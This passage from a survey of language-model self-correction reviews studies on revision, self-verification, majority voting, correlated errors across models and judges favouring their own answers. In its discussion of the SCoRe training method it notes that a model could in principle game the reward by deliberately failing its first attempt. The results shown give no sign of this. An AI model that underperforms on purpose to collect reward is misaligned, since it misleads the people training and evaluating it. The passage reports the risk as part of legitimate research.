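Stav and colleagues also tested which tasks suit revision, using five newer models and six benchmarks. One benchmark has 234 logic formulas, for which the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause. The others are BBEH; 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, a set of expert-level problems); and the word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames. For the formulas and games, the model answered, then checked and revised its answer in one further step. For BBEH and HLE, it wrote a separate critique before revising. The table gives percent accuracy before and after revision.

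| Model | Logic formulas | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 → 65.0 | 17.0 → 25.7 | 27.8 → 26.5 | 9.5 → 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 → 93.6 | 28.8 → 31.9 | 35.0 → 34.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 → 92.7 | 35.3 → 47.0 | 39.0 → 42.8 | 13.5 → 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 → 82.9 | 38.2 → 43.4 | 42.0 → 47.8 | 16.5 → 23.5 |
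| Gemini Pro | 97.0 → 100 | 80.9 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 34.2 → 35.4 |

The last row combines results from Gemini 3 Pro Preview with results from Gemini 2.5 Pro on HLE, because the preview became unavailable during the study. On the formulas, revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average. On the multiple-choice questions, only DeepSeek and Flash Lite made statistically significant gains, and Mistral and Haiku did slightly worse on BBEH. Gemini Pro gained little on most tests, perhaps because it had already corrected its errors while reasoning.

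On the formulas, revision changed at most 2.1% of all answers from right to wrong, against up to 13.25% on BBEH and HLE. Those percentages understate the damage to weak models, which have few right answers to lose. Haiku first answered 11% of the HLE questions correctly, and revision made 77% of those answers wrong, which was 8.5% of all its answers. Its accuracy still rose, because the other 89% of its first answers were wrong and revision corrected more of them, equal to 11% of all its answers. After revision, Haiku was right on 23% of the questions it had first answered correctly and 12% of those it had got wrong, so it seems to have been answering afresh more than telling right answers from wrong ones. The recurrence in the previous section gives a limit of about 14% for its accuracy. On the formulas, even Mistral lost only about 6% of its right answers.

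To see whether ease of checking explains such differences, Stav and colleagues had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate the 23 BBEH sub-tasks from 1 to 100 for ease of checking and for the amount of reasoning required. Ease of checking had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from revision (1 would mean an identical ordering), and the amount of reasoning had a correlation of 0.54. The correlation with ease of checking was significant for three of the five models individually. Puzzles about who is lying gained 13.4 points, while film recommendations lost 4.3. Logic-grid puzzles were an exception, gaining the most (16.2 points) despite a rating of only 36 for ease of checking. Another was a bracket-matching task, which was rated easiest to check but gained only 3.1 points.

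In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Haiku replaced 98.7% of its clues during revision, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Flash Lite replaced 85% of its clues and improved from 1.20 to 1.29, so frequent changes don't always lower scores. Still, a model that rewrites nearly every answer is probably not evaluating each one separately, and a developer can check the rewrite rate without an answer key.

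The gain on the formula problems may come partly from better instructions in the revision prompt. Stav and colleagues first told the model to analyse the formula and satisfy every clause, then, when revising, to go through the clauses one at a time. They made sure that the revision prompt added no new facts about the task, but it did add a better procedure. Putting that procedure in the first prompt would show how much of the gain depends on a second pass. They also compared revision only with a single answer, so the study doesn't show whether voting over two or three answers would have done as well with the same amount of compute.

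### Strong models that spoil right answers

Revision can spoil more answers when more of the first answers are correct. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, tested o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, reasoning models from early 2025, on five tasks. One was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. After one round of Self-Refine, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on this game fell from 84.7% to 52.0%, because it changed 5.1% of all its answers from wrong to right and 37.8% from right to wrong. o3-mini stayed at 86.7% because it corrected 11.2% of its answers and spoiled another 11.2%. Average accuracy over the five tasks fell from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 73% to 70% for o3-mini.

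Anyone can check a Game of 24 answer with a few sums, so a task that is easy to check does not guarantee careful revision. However, some of the losses may come from the format of the revised answers rather than from bad reasoning. On the same puzzles, a method that critiques answers with a checklist of yes-or-no questions took o3-mini from 86.7% to zero. Bad reasoning is unlikely to explain losing every puzzle. A formatting problem is more plausible, and a milder version of it could have contributed to R1's drop.

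Wan and colleagues propose replacing the critique with a description of the task. The model writes down the type of problem, the quantities and the constraints, then uses this description to solve the problem again. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the Game of 24 rose from 38.8% to 87.8%, and it changed only 2.0% of its answers from right to wrong, compared with 24.5% under Self-Refine. The new prompt stopped the collapse, but R1's accuracy rose only from 84.7% to 85.7% because it changed 12.2% of its answers from wrong to right and 11.2% from right to wrong.

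*The self-critique paradox* (2025), from the data company Snorkel AI, describes five rounds of criticism and revision on 50 visual reasoning tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini. On tasks where the first score was at least 75%, Sonnet's score fell from 98.1% to 56.9% and o4-mini's from 94.2% to 78.4%. In one case the critic reported a two-pixel discrepancy that did not exist and changed a correct "yes" to "no". On tasks where the first score was below 35%, Sonnet's score rose from 0% to 60% and o4-mini's from 0% to 20%.

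These percentages rest on very few tasks. Eight tasks got worse for Sonnet and five for o4-mini, while the gains on hard tasks came from three tasks for Sonnet and one for o4-mini. Snorkel AI also sorted the tasks by their first score, which exaggerates the contrast between easy and hard tasks. Scores of 98% have almost no room to rise and scores of zero cannot fall, so some of the change would appear even if the models answered again without any critique. That cannot account for the 10% drop in overall accuracy. But Snorkel AI's advice to skip critique on easy tasks and use three to five rounds on hard ones needs a larger test, with repeated answering as a control.

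The direction of the change agrees with the academic results. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. The size of the harm ranges from nothing for Gemini Pro to more than 30 points for R1, and it depends on the prompt as well as the model.

### Rewriting eight answers and then voting

If single revisions are unreliable, a loop can revise several answers and choose the most common final answer. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) used this method with eight candidates per problem and four rounds of revision. In each round, the model continued or rewrote each candidate's working, criticised it and corrected it. For some models and rounds, the corrections broke more individual answers than they fixed, but mistakes scattered across a few candidates often did not change which answer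 was most common.

Bilal and colleagues also ran the loop without the critique, giving the correcting step only the working, which separates the effect of criticism from that of rewriting. MATH500, OlympiadBench and AMC are sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model and test | Vote on eight first drafts | Rewriting without critique, then vote | Rewriting with critique, then vote |
|---|---|---|---|
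| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | 29.4% | 55.6% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, OlympiadBench | 12.5% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, AMC | 17.5% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 79.0% | 80.4% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OlympiadBench | 39.5% | 44.9% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC | 60.0% | 65.0% | 67.5% |

On MATH500, the full loop raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score by 28.6 points. Rewriting alone accounted for 26.2 points, and the critique added the other 2.4. Some of that 2.4-point gain may come from the extra model call the critique requires in each round, rather than from its content.

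It is less clear why rewriting helped so much. Bilal and colleagues argue that a model's first answer often differs by chance from its most likely answer, and that another pass removes some of these accidental differences. Formatting could also have contributed. A program extracted each answer and compared it with the reference after light clean-up, so a rewrite that stated the same result more cleanly could be marked correct when the first answer had been marked wrong.

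In a geometry problem that they print in full, as with Christina's gift bags, a good rewrite followed a muddled critique. The draft had the right answer, 28 degrees, but a faulty argument. The critique proposed the equation 124 + x + 90 = 180, which makes the angle negative. The model then wrote a new argument that didn't use the equation and again reached 28 degrees.

Several of the test sets are very small. The AMC scores move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 problems, so the critique's advantage is two problems for the small model and one for the larger. The loop was also tested on AIME, a harder competition, with 30 problems from each of two years, so each problem is worth 3.3 points of that year's score.

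Revision uses far more computation than voting. Eight drafts, each followed by four rounds of three calls, take 104 calls to the model, against eight for the vote, and the later calls have longer prompts. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give voting the same amount of computation. They expect that extra samples would help voting little because they tend to repeat the same ideas. On AIME 2024, going from two samples to 32 raised the number of distinct lines of reasoning only from about 1.2 to 2.5. Their expectation still needs to be tested with equal computation. When Mirzaei equalised computation on Qwen2.5 models of similar size, no method significantly beat voting.

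### Training a model to correct itself

Prompts can only rely on how a model already revises its answers. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to change this behavior through training. Before that training, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of competition problems at the first attempt and 41.4% after reviewing its work. The review changed 4.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 15.8% from right to wrong.

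The researchers first tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. Training on the model's own successful corrections did not help, and the model then changed 19.6% of its answers from right to wrong. Adding examples in which a right answer was left unchanged reduced this to 2.2%, but the share changed from wrong to right also fell, to 2.6%. Another version, trained on wrong answers paired with right ones, gained 1.8 points from revision. When the researchers added pairs of right answers to its training data, revision no longer corrected any wrong answers or spoiled any right ones.

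Another problem with imitation was that the examples contained the old model's mistakes, and the newly trained model made different ones. In a parallel experiment on code, fine-tuning on pairs raised the success rate at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the fine-tuned model revised its own programs, its success rate fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch because the model trains on attempts it has just written and receives a reward for correct ones. But a model rewarded for its final answer can learn to give its best answer on the first attempt and then repeat it, which earns as much on the training problems as learning to correct mistakes. Kumar and colleagues saw their models drift toward this behaviour. Their method, SCoRe, counters it in two stages.

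In the first stage, the model earns a reward for a correct second attempt, while a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It cannot do much better at the first try, so it has to learn to improve on what it wrote. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. With r₁ and r₂ equal to 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the total is:

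reward = r₁ + r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁)

The multiplier α sets the size of the bonus. Taking α = 2 for illustration gives these totals:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward without bonus | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |

The model now receives a large penalty for changing a right answer to a wrong one. As a side effect, a wrong answer followed by a right one receives more total reward than two right answers, so a model could in principle increase its reward by failing the first attempt on purpose. The mathematics results show no sign of this, since first-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus.

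The method requires an answer key during training, or tests for code. Without them, there would be no way to tell a correction from a new error, and the bonus would reward any change. The finished model revises without a key, but it learned to do so from external feedback. The method is therefore limited to tasks with answers a program can check.

After training, the model scored 60.0% on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. Revision changed 5.8% of all answers from wrong to right and 1.4% from right to wrong. K, the share of right answers kept, rose from 0.70 to 0.98, and C, the share of wrong answers corrected, rose from about 0.10 to 0.145. The model mostly learned to leave right answers alone. Kumar and colleagues' abstract reports an improvement of 15.6 points, which is the difference between the trained model's 4.4-point gain from revision and the original model's 11.2-point loss.

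A stricter comparison is with a model trained by reinforcement learning to answer once, which scored 61.8%. SCoRe's second attempt was 2.6 points better but required another call. Removing the first stage of training lowered SCoRe's final score to 61.4%, and removing the bonus lowered it to 62.6%. On a programming benchmark separate from the training problems, the gain from revision was larger. The score rose from 52.4% to 64.6%, as revision corrected wrong answers on 15.2% of the problems and spoiled correct ones on 3.0%.

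With SCoRe, revision followed by voting also beat voting alone at 32 solutions per problem. Voting over 32 independent samples raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while drawing 16 samples, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points. The number of solutions was the same, but a revision has a longer prompt than a fresh attempt. Revision rarely beats voting over the same number of answers, and here it required a model trained to revise.

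Kumar and colleagues trained for only one round of revision. Wan and colleagues later followed three other trained systems through five rounds on 60 AIME problems. S²R, which uses reinforcement learning to teach checking and correction, repaired ten answers and spoiled eleven. STaSC, which fine-tunes small models on corrections they generated themselves, spoiled three answers in the first round and repaired none in any of the five rounds. SuperCorrect, which learns from solution templates, repaired seven and spoiled one. The numbers are too small to rank the systems, but they show that training for correction doesn't ensure steady improvement over repeated rounds.

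The larger development was models that correct mistakes while working out an answer. In a later addition to their survey, Kamoi and colleagues point to OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model trained by reinforcement learning to recognise and fix mistakes as it reasons. DeepSeek-R1 followed in early 2025, and its developers reported that rewarding correct final answers was enough to produce this kind of checking.

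### Repairs within one chain of reasoning

Models without such training can do some of this too. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had seven models each write the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then introduced an error, for example by moving a decimal point or swapping multiplication for division. The original model continued the altered text as if it were its own, without being asked to look for mistakes.

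In one GSM8K problem, Eliza earns 1.2 times her usual rate for overtime. The altered solution used 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated an overtime rate of $15, then wrote that the problem gives 1.2, changed the rate to $12 and continued the solution.

On GSM8K as a whole, R1 reached the right answer 89.3% of the time after a planted error, compared with 96.4% without one. QwQ, an early reasoning model from the developers of Qwen, scored 66.4% after a planted error. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, neither marketed as a reasoning model, scored 43.1% and 41.8%. The three smallest models fell from around 90% to between 9% and 12%. The larger non-reasoning models could therefore often recover unprompted, but they failed on more than half of the problems, many of which contained quite simple errors.

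QwQ's ability also depended on familiar wording. When it continued a solution that another model had started, its success rate dropped from 66.4% to 24.0%. It often did not start its usual self-questioning when the opening was in a different style. R1's success rate was almost unaffected, at 87.0%.

Planted errors are probably easier to catch than natural ones, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge. Eliza's overtime rate contradicts a number in the question, so a model can catch the error by comparing the two. A model that has misunderstood what the 0.75 in Christina's problem means has no such contradiction to notice. Planted text may also stand out because the model would never have written it. Correcting planted errors and correcting one's own may not be the same skill. In Kumar and colleagues' programming experiment, the model that got better at repairing someone else's programs got worse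 when it revised its own.

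## Tests of scoring and choosing among candidates

A model may also judge its own answers differently from those of other models. Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 open-weight models on nine benchmarks. Each verifier received a question and an answer presented as a student's, reasoned about the answer in writing, and then judged it "correct" or "incorrect" without revising it.

In self-verification, a model judges its own answers. In same-family verification, it judges answers from other models in its family, as when Qwen3-32B judges answers from Qwen3-8B. In cross-family verification, it judges answers from models in other families, such as Llama 3. Most of the comparisons use the 21 models that were trained further after the base stage, in which a model only learns to predict text.

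### Why a verifier's accuracy misleads

The share of a verifier's verdicts that are right can be a misleading measure of how much it improves answers. If a generator is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts everything is 90% accurate but adds nothing. If a generator is right half the time, a verifier that accepts 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones is only 75% accurate, but 73% of the answers it accepts are correct, a gain of 23 percentage points.

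In the experiments, too, models that were better at solving the problems verified their own answers more accurately, but they accepted more of their own wrong answers, and their verifier gain did not rise.

Lu and colleagues' resampling tests, mentioned earlier, used the three smallest models from each of four families. Generator-verifier pairs with a higher predicted verifier gain improved more. A real loop can still fall short of the prediction because its attempts are limited. In these tests, the generator had at most ten attempts, and the loop returned the last answer if the verifier rejected them all.

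The strict verifier from the theory section accepts 30% of right answers and 3% of wrong ones. With a generator that is right 60% of the time and unlimited attempts, 94% of the returned answers are right. With only ten attempts, the verifier rejects all of them on about 12% of questions, and the loop then returns a rejected answer, which is right only 52% of the time. This lowers the loop's overall accuracy to 89%, even if all questions are equally hard.

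### Judging one's own answers and other models'

Gains were smallest when models verified their own answers, slightly larger when they verified answers from other models in the same family, and largest when they verified answers from other families. The differences were largest for Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the strongest families in the study, which gained almost nothing from judging their own answers.

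Part of this contrast comes from how accurate the generators are to begin with. If a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, regardless of which model wrote them, keeping only the answers it accepts raises accuracy from 40% to 67% for a weak generator, but only from 90% to 96% for a strong one. A strong model that verifies itself is checking a strong generator, while its cross-family average includes many weaker ones. Its gain from self-verification would therefore be smaller even if it did not favor its own answers.

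The false acceptance rate does not depend on the generator's accuracy in this way, and it was also higher for strong models judging themselves or their family. However, strong generators may make mistakes that are harder for any judge to spot. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical image questions, adjusted for differences between generators and still found that models accepted their own wrong answers more often than those of other models.

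Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were. They converted each solution into a list of numbers that represents its content and compared the lists. The verifier accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions were more like the generator's. The gain fell as similarity rose when the two models came from different families, but gains within a family were too small to show a clear trend.

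They interpret this correlation as a bias toward familiar-looking reasoning. Shared mistakes would explain it just as well, because two models that misread a question in the same way will also write similar solutions. In either case, the practical advice is to choose a verifier whose solutions differ from the generator's.

Reasoning training widened the difference between how well models judge their own answers and how well they judge those of other models. Lu and colleagues compared the base and finished versions of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The finished models in both families accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from self-verification, but they became more useful for verifying answers from other model families, with the larger improvement in Qwen3. The finished Qwen3 models were also far better at solving the problems, which alone left less room for self-verification to help.

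### Whether reasoning models have already checked

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from verifying their own answers because they already check their work while solving. The team searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me verify", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of outputs from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

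This could explain the results without any favouritism. Suppose a model's first drafts are right 60% of the time, and it corrects half of the wrong ones before answering. Its final answers are then 80% right, and the remaining errors are the ones its check missed. If a second check misses them too, its false acceptance rate is 100% and accuracy does not improve. The same check would catch half the errors of another generator that is right 60% of the time and does not check its work, raising accuracy among accepted answers to 75%.

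The evidence for the explanation is indirect. A single "wait" counts as a check even if no check follows, and longer outputs have more chances to include one of the phrases. The four families also differ in many other ways. Still, some reasoning models do catch errors as they work. In the planted-error tests by Silver and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 usually recovered without a prompt to look for mistakes. A more direct test would be to turn Qwen3's reasoning off while it solves problems and on while it verifies its answers, then measure whether self-verification improves results more.

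### Which tasks are easier to check than to solve

Verification helped most with Sudoku, logic formulas and the two sets of mathematics problems. Its advantage on the puzzles probably came from the check being a series of short, separate steps, such as going through the clauses of a logic formula to test proposed values. Finding values that satisfy a long formula can take an enormous search, but avoiding such a search probably doesn't explain the advantage here, because the formulas had at most eight variables and the Sudoku grids at most 12 empty cells.

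Verification helped less with matrix multiplication, where the verifier more or less has to redo the calculation, and with questions about science, social science and everyday knowledge. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either. Self-verification produced little gain on any type of task.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found that a model can recognise some facts that it cannot recall. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it as an answer. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models lost much of their ability to produce the old ones but kept more of their ability to verify them.

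After training on a new cure meant to replace the old one for the same disease, the models gave the new cure when asked but accepted both as correct. The new training text contained no statement that the old cure was wrong. A critic that relies on memory could therefore approve an outdated answer that the model would no longer give.

Davidson and colleagues found similar patterns in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 when they tested the models on stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. For NBA games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. If it rejected its own wrong answers as often as it rejected altered scores, about 87% of the answers left after filtering would be correct.

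That condition probably fails, because the researchers made up the altered scores, while a model's own wrong answer is one it already found plausible. Davidson and colleagues did not test best-of-N selection, so their results don't contradict the small gains that Lu and colleagues found on knowledge questions. The amount of training data about a fact also matters. With very little, a model can neither recall nor recognise the fact, and with plenty it can do both, so checking can help only with the facts in between.

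More reasoning barely changed how often the models recalled facts or their overall accuracy at verifying them, so the gap remained. However, it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept statements, whether right or wrong.

### Judging hard proofs

The models in Lu and colleagues' study had at most 72 billion parameters. Their "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, so some pairs counted as cross-family are related. The researchers also capped outputs at 8,192 tokens and discarded any output without a final answer in the required format, which may have removed many long attempts at hard problems. The results therefore don't establish how well the leading models judge their own answers.

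Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had three leading models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) write solutions to 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which asked for a proof or another open-ended answer. Human experts spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions and marked 58% of the steps correct. They counted a step as wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake or lacked sufficient justification.

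The three models and 26 others then judged the same steps. The rates below follow from two kinds of average that Pandit and colleagues report for each verifier.

| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97% | 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 90% |

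The weak verifiers rarely flagged any problems. In one solution, Gemini proved that an equation holds at a single point and then used it as if it held everywhere. The open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step without mentioning the gap.

GPT-5 and Gemini were more likely to accept correct steps in their own solutions than in other models' solutions. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but 85.1% of GPT-5's. Gemini also caught a smaller share of errors in its own solutions than in the other models'. This may be because its errors were harder to find, rather than because of self-preference, since GPT-5 also had the most trouble with them. All three models found Claude's errors easiest to catch.

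Pandit and colleagues also conclude that verifying is easier than solving, because each model judged more of its steps correctly than it had written correctly. But that is easy to achieve. If 58% of a model's steps are right, accepting every step already gives 58% correct verdicts. To do better, a verifier only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones.

Extra computation helped when the verifier used it to reason for longer. Moving gpt-oss-120B from low to high reasoning effort raised a score that rewards accuracy on both right and wrong steps from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference, as expected if the verdicts shared the same mistakes.

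### Answers that are consistent but wrong

Voting over answers can also reinforce a model's errors. If a model picks the right option 30% of the time and one wrong option 45% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost always choose the wrong one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) measured this effect on 198 hard science problems. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the problems for a small Qwen model and 65.7% for a small Llama model. Average accuracy still rose, by 2.7 and 4.0 points respectively, because accuracy rose a great deal on a few problems.

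In the extreme case, a model gives the same wrong answer every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model's standard answer and 15 further samples were all wrong and meant the same thing. Larger Qwen2.5 and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller ones did, but they made about as many consistent errors, or slightly more.

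Methods that treat disagreement among samples as a warning sign can't flag errors that the model repeats in every sample. Tan and colleagues rated error-detection methods by AUROC, the probability that a method gives a random wrong answer a higher error score than a random right one, where 0.5 is chance. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a measure of variation between samples scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on consistent ones. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.76 on inconsistent errors and 0.63 on consistent ones.

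Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers less common but more likely to match each other. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) compared Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. For example, if a model's wrong answers to a problem are $18 three times and $32 twice, four of the ten possible pairs match, a rate of 40%. Turning reasoning on raised the match rate for Qwen3-8B from 38% to 51% on competition mathematics and from 65% to 77% on hard science questions. The rate rose in all ten comparisons of model and benchmark.

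Reasoning also reduced the share of problems where fewer than half the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6%, so voting could fail on fewer problems. Althoubi tried giving more weight to confident answers, but none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark reliably beat a plain vote.

Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, sampled 16 answers to each of 150 competition problems from each of three open reasoning models. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the 16 samples included the right answer only 43% of the time, so even a perfect scorer would have left more than half of the errors in place.

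### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

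Models from the same company made more of the same errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because wrong answers counted as correct whenever they matched a mistake in the key.

Using random guessing as the baseline for these comparisons overstates how closely models' errors are linked, because some wrong options attract almost anyone. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead uses other models' wrong answers to each question to estimate how often two models should agree on it. Faulty questions can also inflate the figures. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found a question on which all 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and traced this kind of agreement to flaws in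 the test.

Shared errors seem much rarer when models write their own answers. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B was consistently wrong, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with the 60%, because it includes questions that Llama answered correctly. Open questions also allow many more possible wrong answers.

Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, measured how strongly errors are correlated, on a scale where 0 means that they are independent. The correlation was 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 within a family and 0.47 across families. Changing families therefore helped, but most of the correlation remained. Liu uses such figures to estimate how often a whole panel of M models gives the same wrong answer:

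shared-error rate = chance that all M models are wrong × s^M

If four models are each wrong on 30% of questions and their errors are independent, all four will be wrong together on 0.8% of questions. Under Liu's model, a correlation of 0.47 raises this to about 11%. How often they all give the same wrong answer also depends on s, the chance that a model, when wrong, gives the most common wrong answer. At that correlation, all four give the same wrong answer on 0.7% of questions if s is 0.5 and on 7.5% if s is 0.9.

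The measured rate was zero on two sets of AIME problems, 3.0% on hard science questions, 4.0% on olympiad mathematics and 14.3% on a broad knowledge test with ten options per question. Some of the science errors came from a shared habit, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit. When all four models agreed on a science answer, they were right only 76.9% of the time.

### Disagreement as a warning

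Disagreement between models can flag errors that one model misses. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how low a probability a second model assigned to the words of the first model's answer. On the knowledge test MMLU, this signal had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. On GSM8K the advantage was small, 0.62 compared with 0.58.

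They also asked the second model directly whether the answer was correct, and had it answer the question itself to see whether the two answers matched. The table shows average AUROC for pairs in which the second model was clearly more accurate.

| Signal from the second model | MMLU | Trivia with a source text | Trivia from memory | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict on the answer | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
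| How improbable it finds the answer | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Whether its own answer matches | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The direct verdicts were barely better than guessing, but the models had at most 8 billion parameters and gave these verdicts without reasoning first. Solving the problem again was the best of the three signals on every test, but it takes more computation. The improbability signal failed when the two models had similar gaps in their knowledge, and in one pairing on trivia questions it scored 0.42, worse than chance.

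Liu found the same advantage for solving problems again when the models were larger. Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate answers per question, and Liu compared three ways of choosing among them. The first was a majority vote, and the second used Qwen's scores of its own candidates. In the third, a panel of Qwen, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 solved each problem without seeing the candidates, and the panel's most common answer determined the choice.

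| Test | Majority vote | Qwen scores its own | Panel of four | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| MATH500 | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| Hard science (GPQA) | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

Self-scoring never clearly beat the vote, and on most tests it did worse. The panel's advantage comes partly from its members' ability, since another model may be better at the problem than Qwen. Liu tried to separate this effect from the benefit of using different models by testing panels of equally accurate models. Distinct models still beat repeated samples of one model by 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024, but that is a difference of only four or five problems on a 30-problem test.

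When one model is clearly stronger, using it alone may work better. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but some of those right answers were probably lucky guesses, since the questions were multiple-choice and so many models answered them. Ma and Zhang likewise found that letting a stronger model overrule a weaker one's vote was no better than using the stronger model alone, even with only eight answers from it.

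Ma and Zhang found that running code was a more useful check. Each model wrote eight programs per problem, and if enough of them agreed on an answer that differed from the vote, that answer replaced it. For every 100 answers, requiring five programs to agree corrected 2.8 and changed 0.7 from right to wrong. Requiring six corrected 2.6 and changed none from right to wrong. When the model instead reasoned through the problem eight more times, it rarely overturned the vote.

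## Tests of whether a model favours its own work

In tests by Lu and colleagues, the strongest models accepted more wrong answers when they judged their own work than when they judged answers from other model families. Self-preference is only one possible cause. A model may rate its own answer highly because the answer is good, because it matches the model's usual style, because it rests on an assumption the model would make again, or because the model recognises the text as its own and favours it.

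Suppose a model writes the $18 answer to Christina's gift-bag problem and then approves it as critic. If it also approves another model's $18 answer, the shared misreading of the problem is enough to explain the approval. If it approves only its own answer, the answer's style or the model's recognition of its own work must play a part.

Experiments separate these causes by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed.

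| Held fixed | Changed | What a difference would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | The judge: its author or an outside model | The author values the answer differently, whatever its quality |
| The question and the judge | Whose wrong answer the judge sees | The judge favours its own errors, beyond its general trouble with the question |
| The text and the judge | The name on the text | The stated author sways the judge |
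| The question and the error | Whether the error appears in the model's answer or the user's message | The model's role in the conversation affects whether it corrects the error |

### Recognition and preference

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) distinguishes self-preference from self-recognition, the ability to tell one's own output from text by other models or people. A model can have either without the other. It might, for example, prefer its own summaries without being able to identify them. In tests on news summaries, models showed both, and the better a model recognised its own text, the more strongly it preferred it.

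This correlation is consistent with recognition causing the preference. A distinctive style could also produce the correlation by making a text both easy to recognise and attractive to the judge. News summaries have no answer key, so a model that prefers its own summary may have written the better one.

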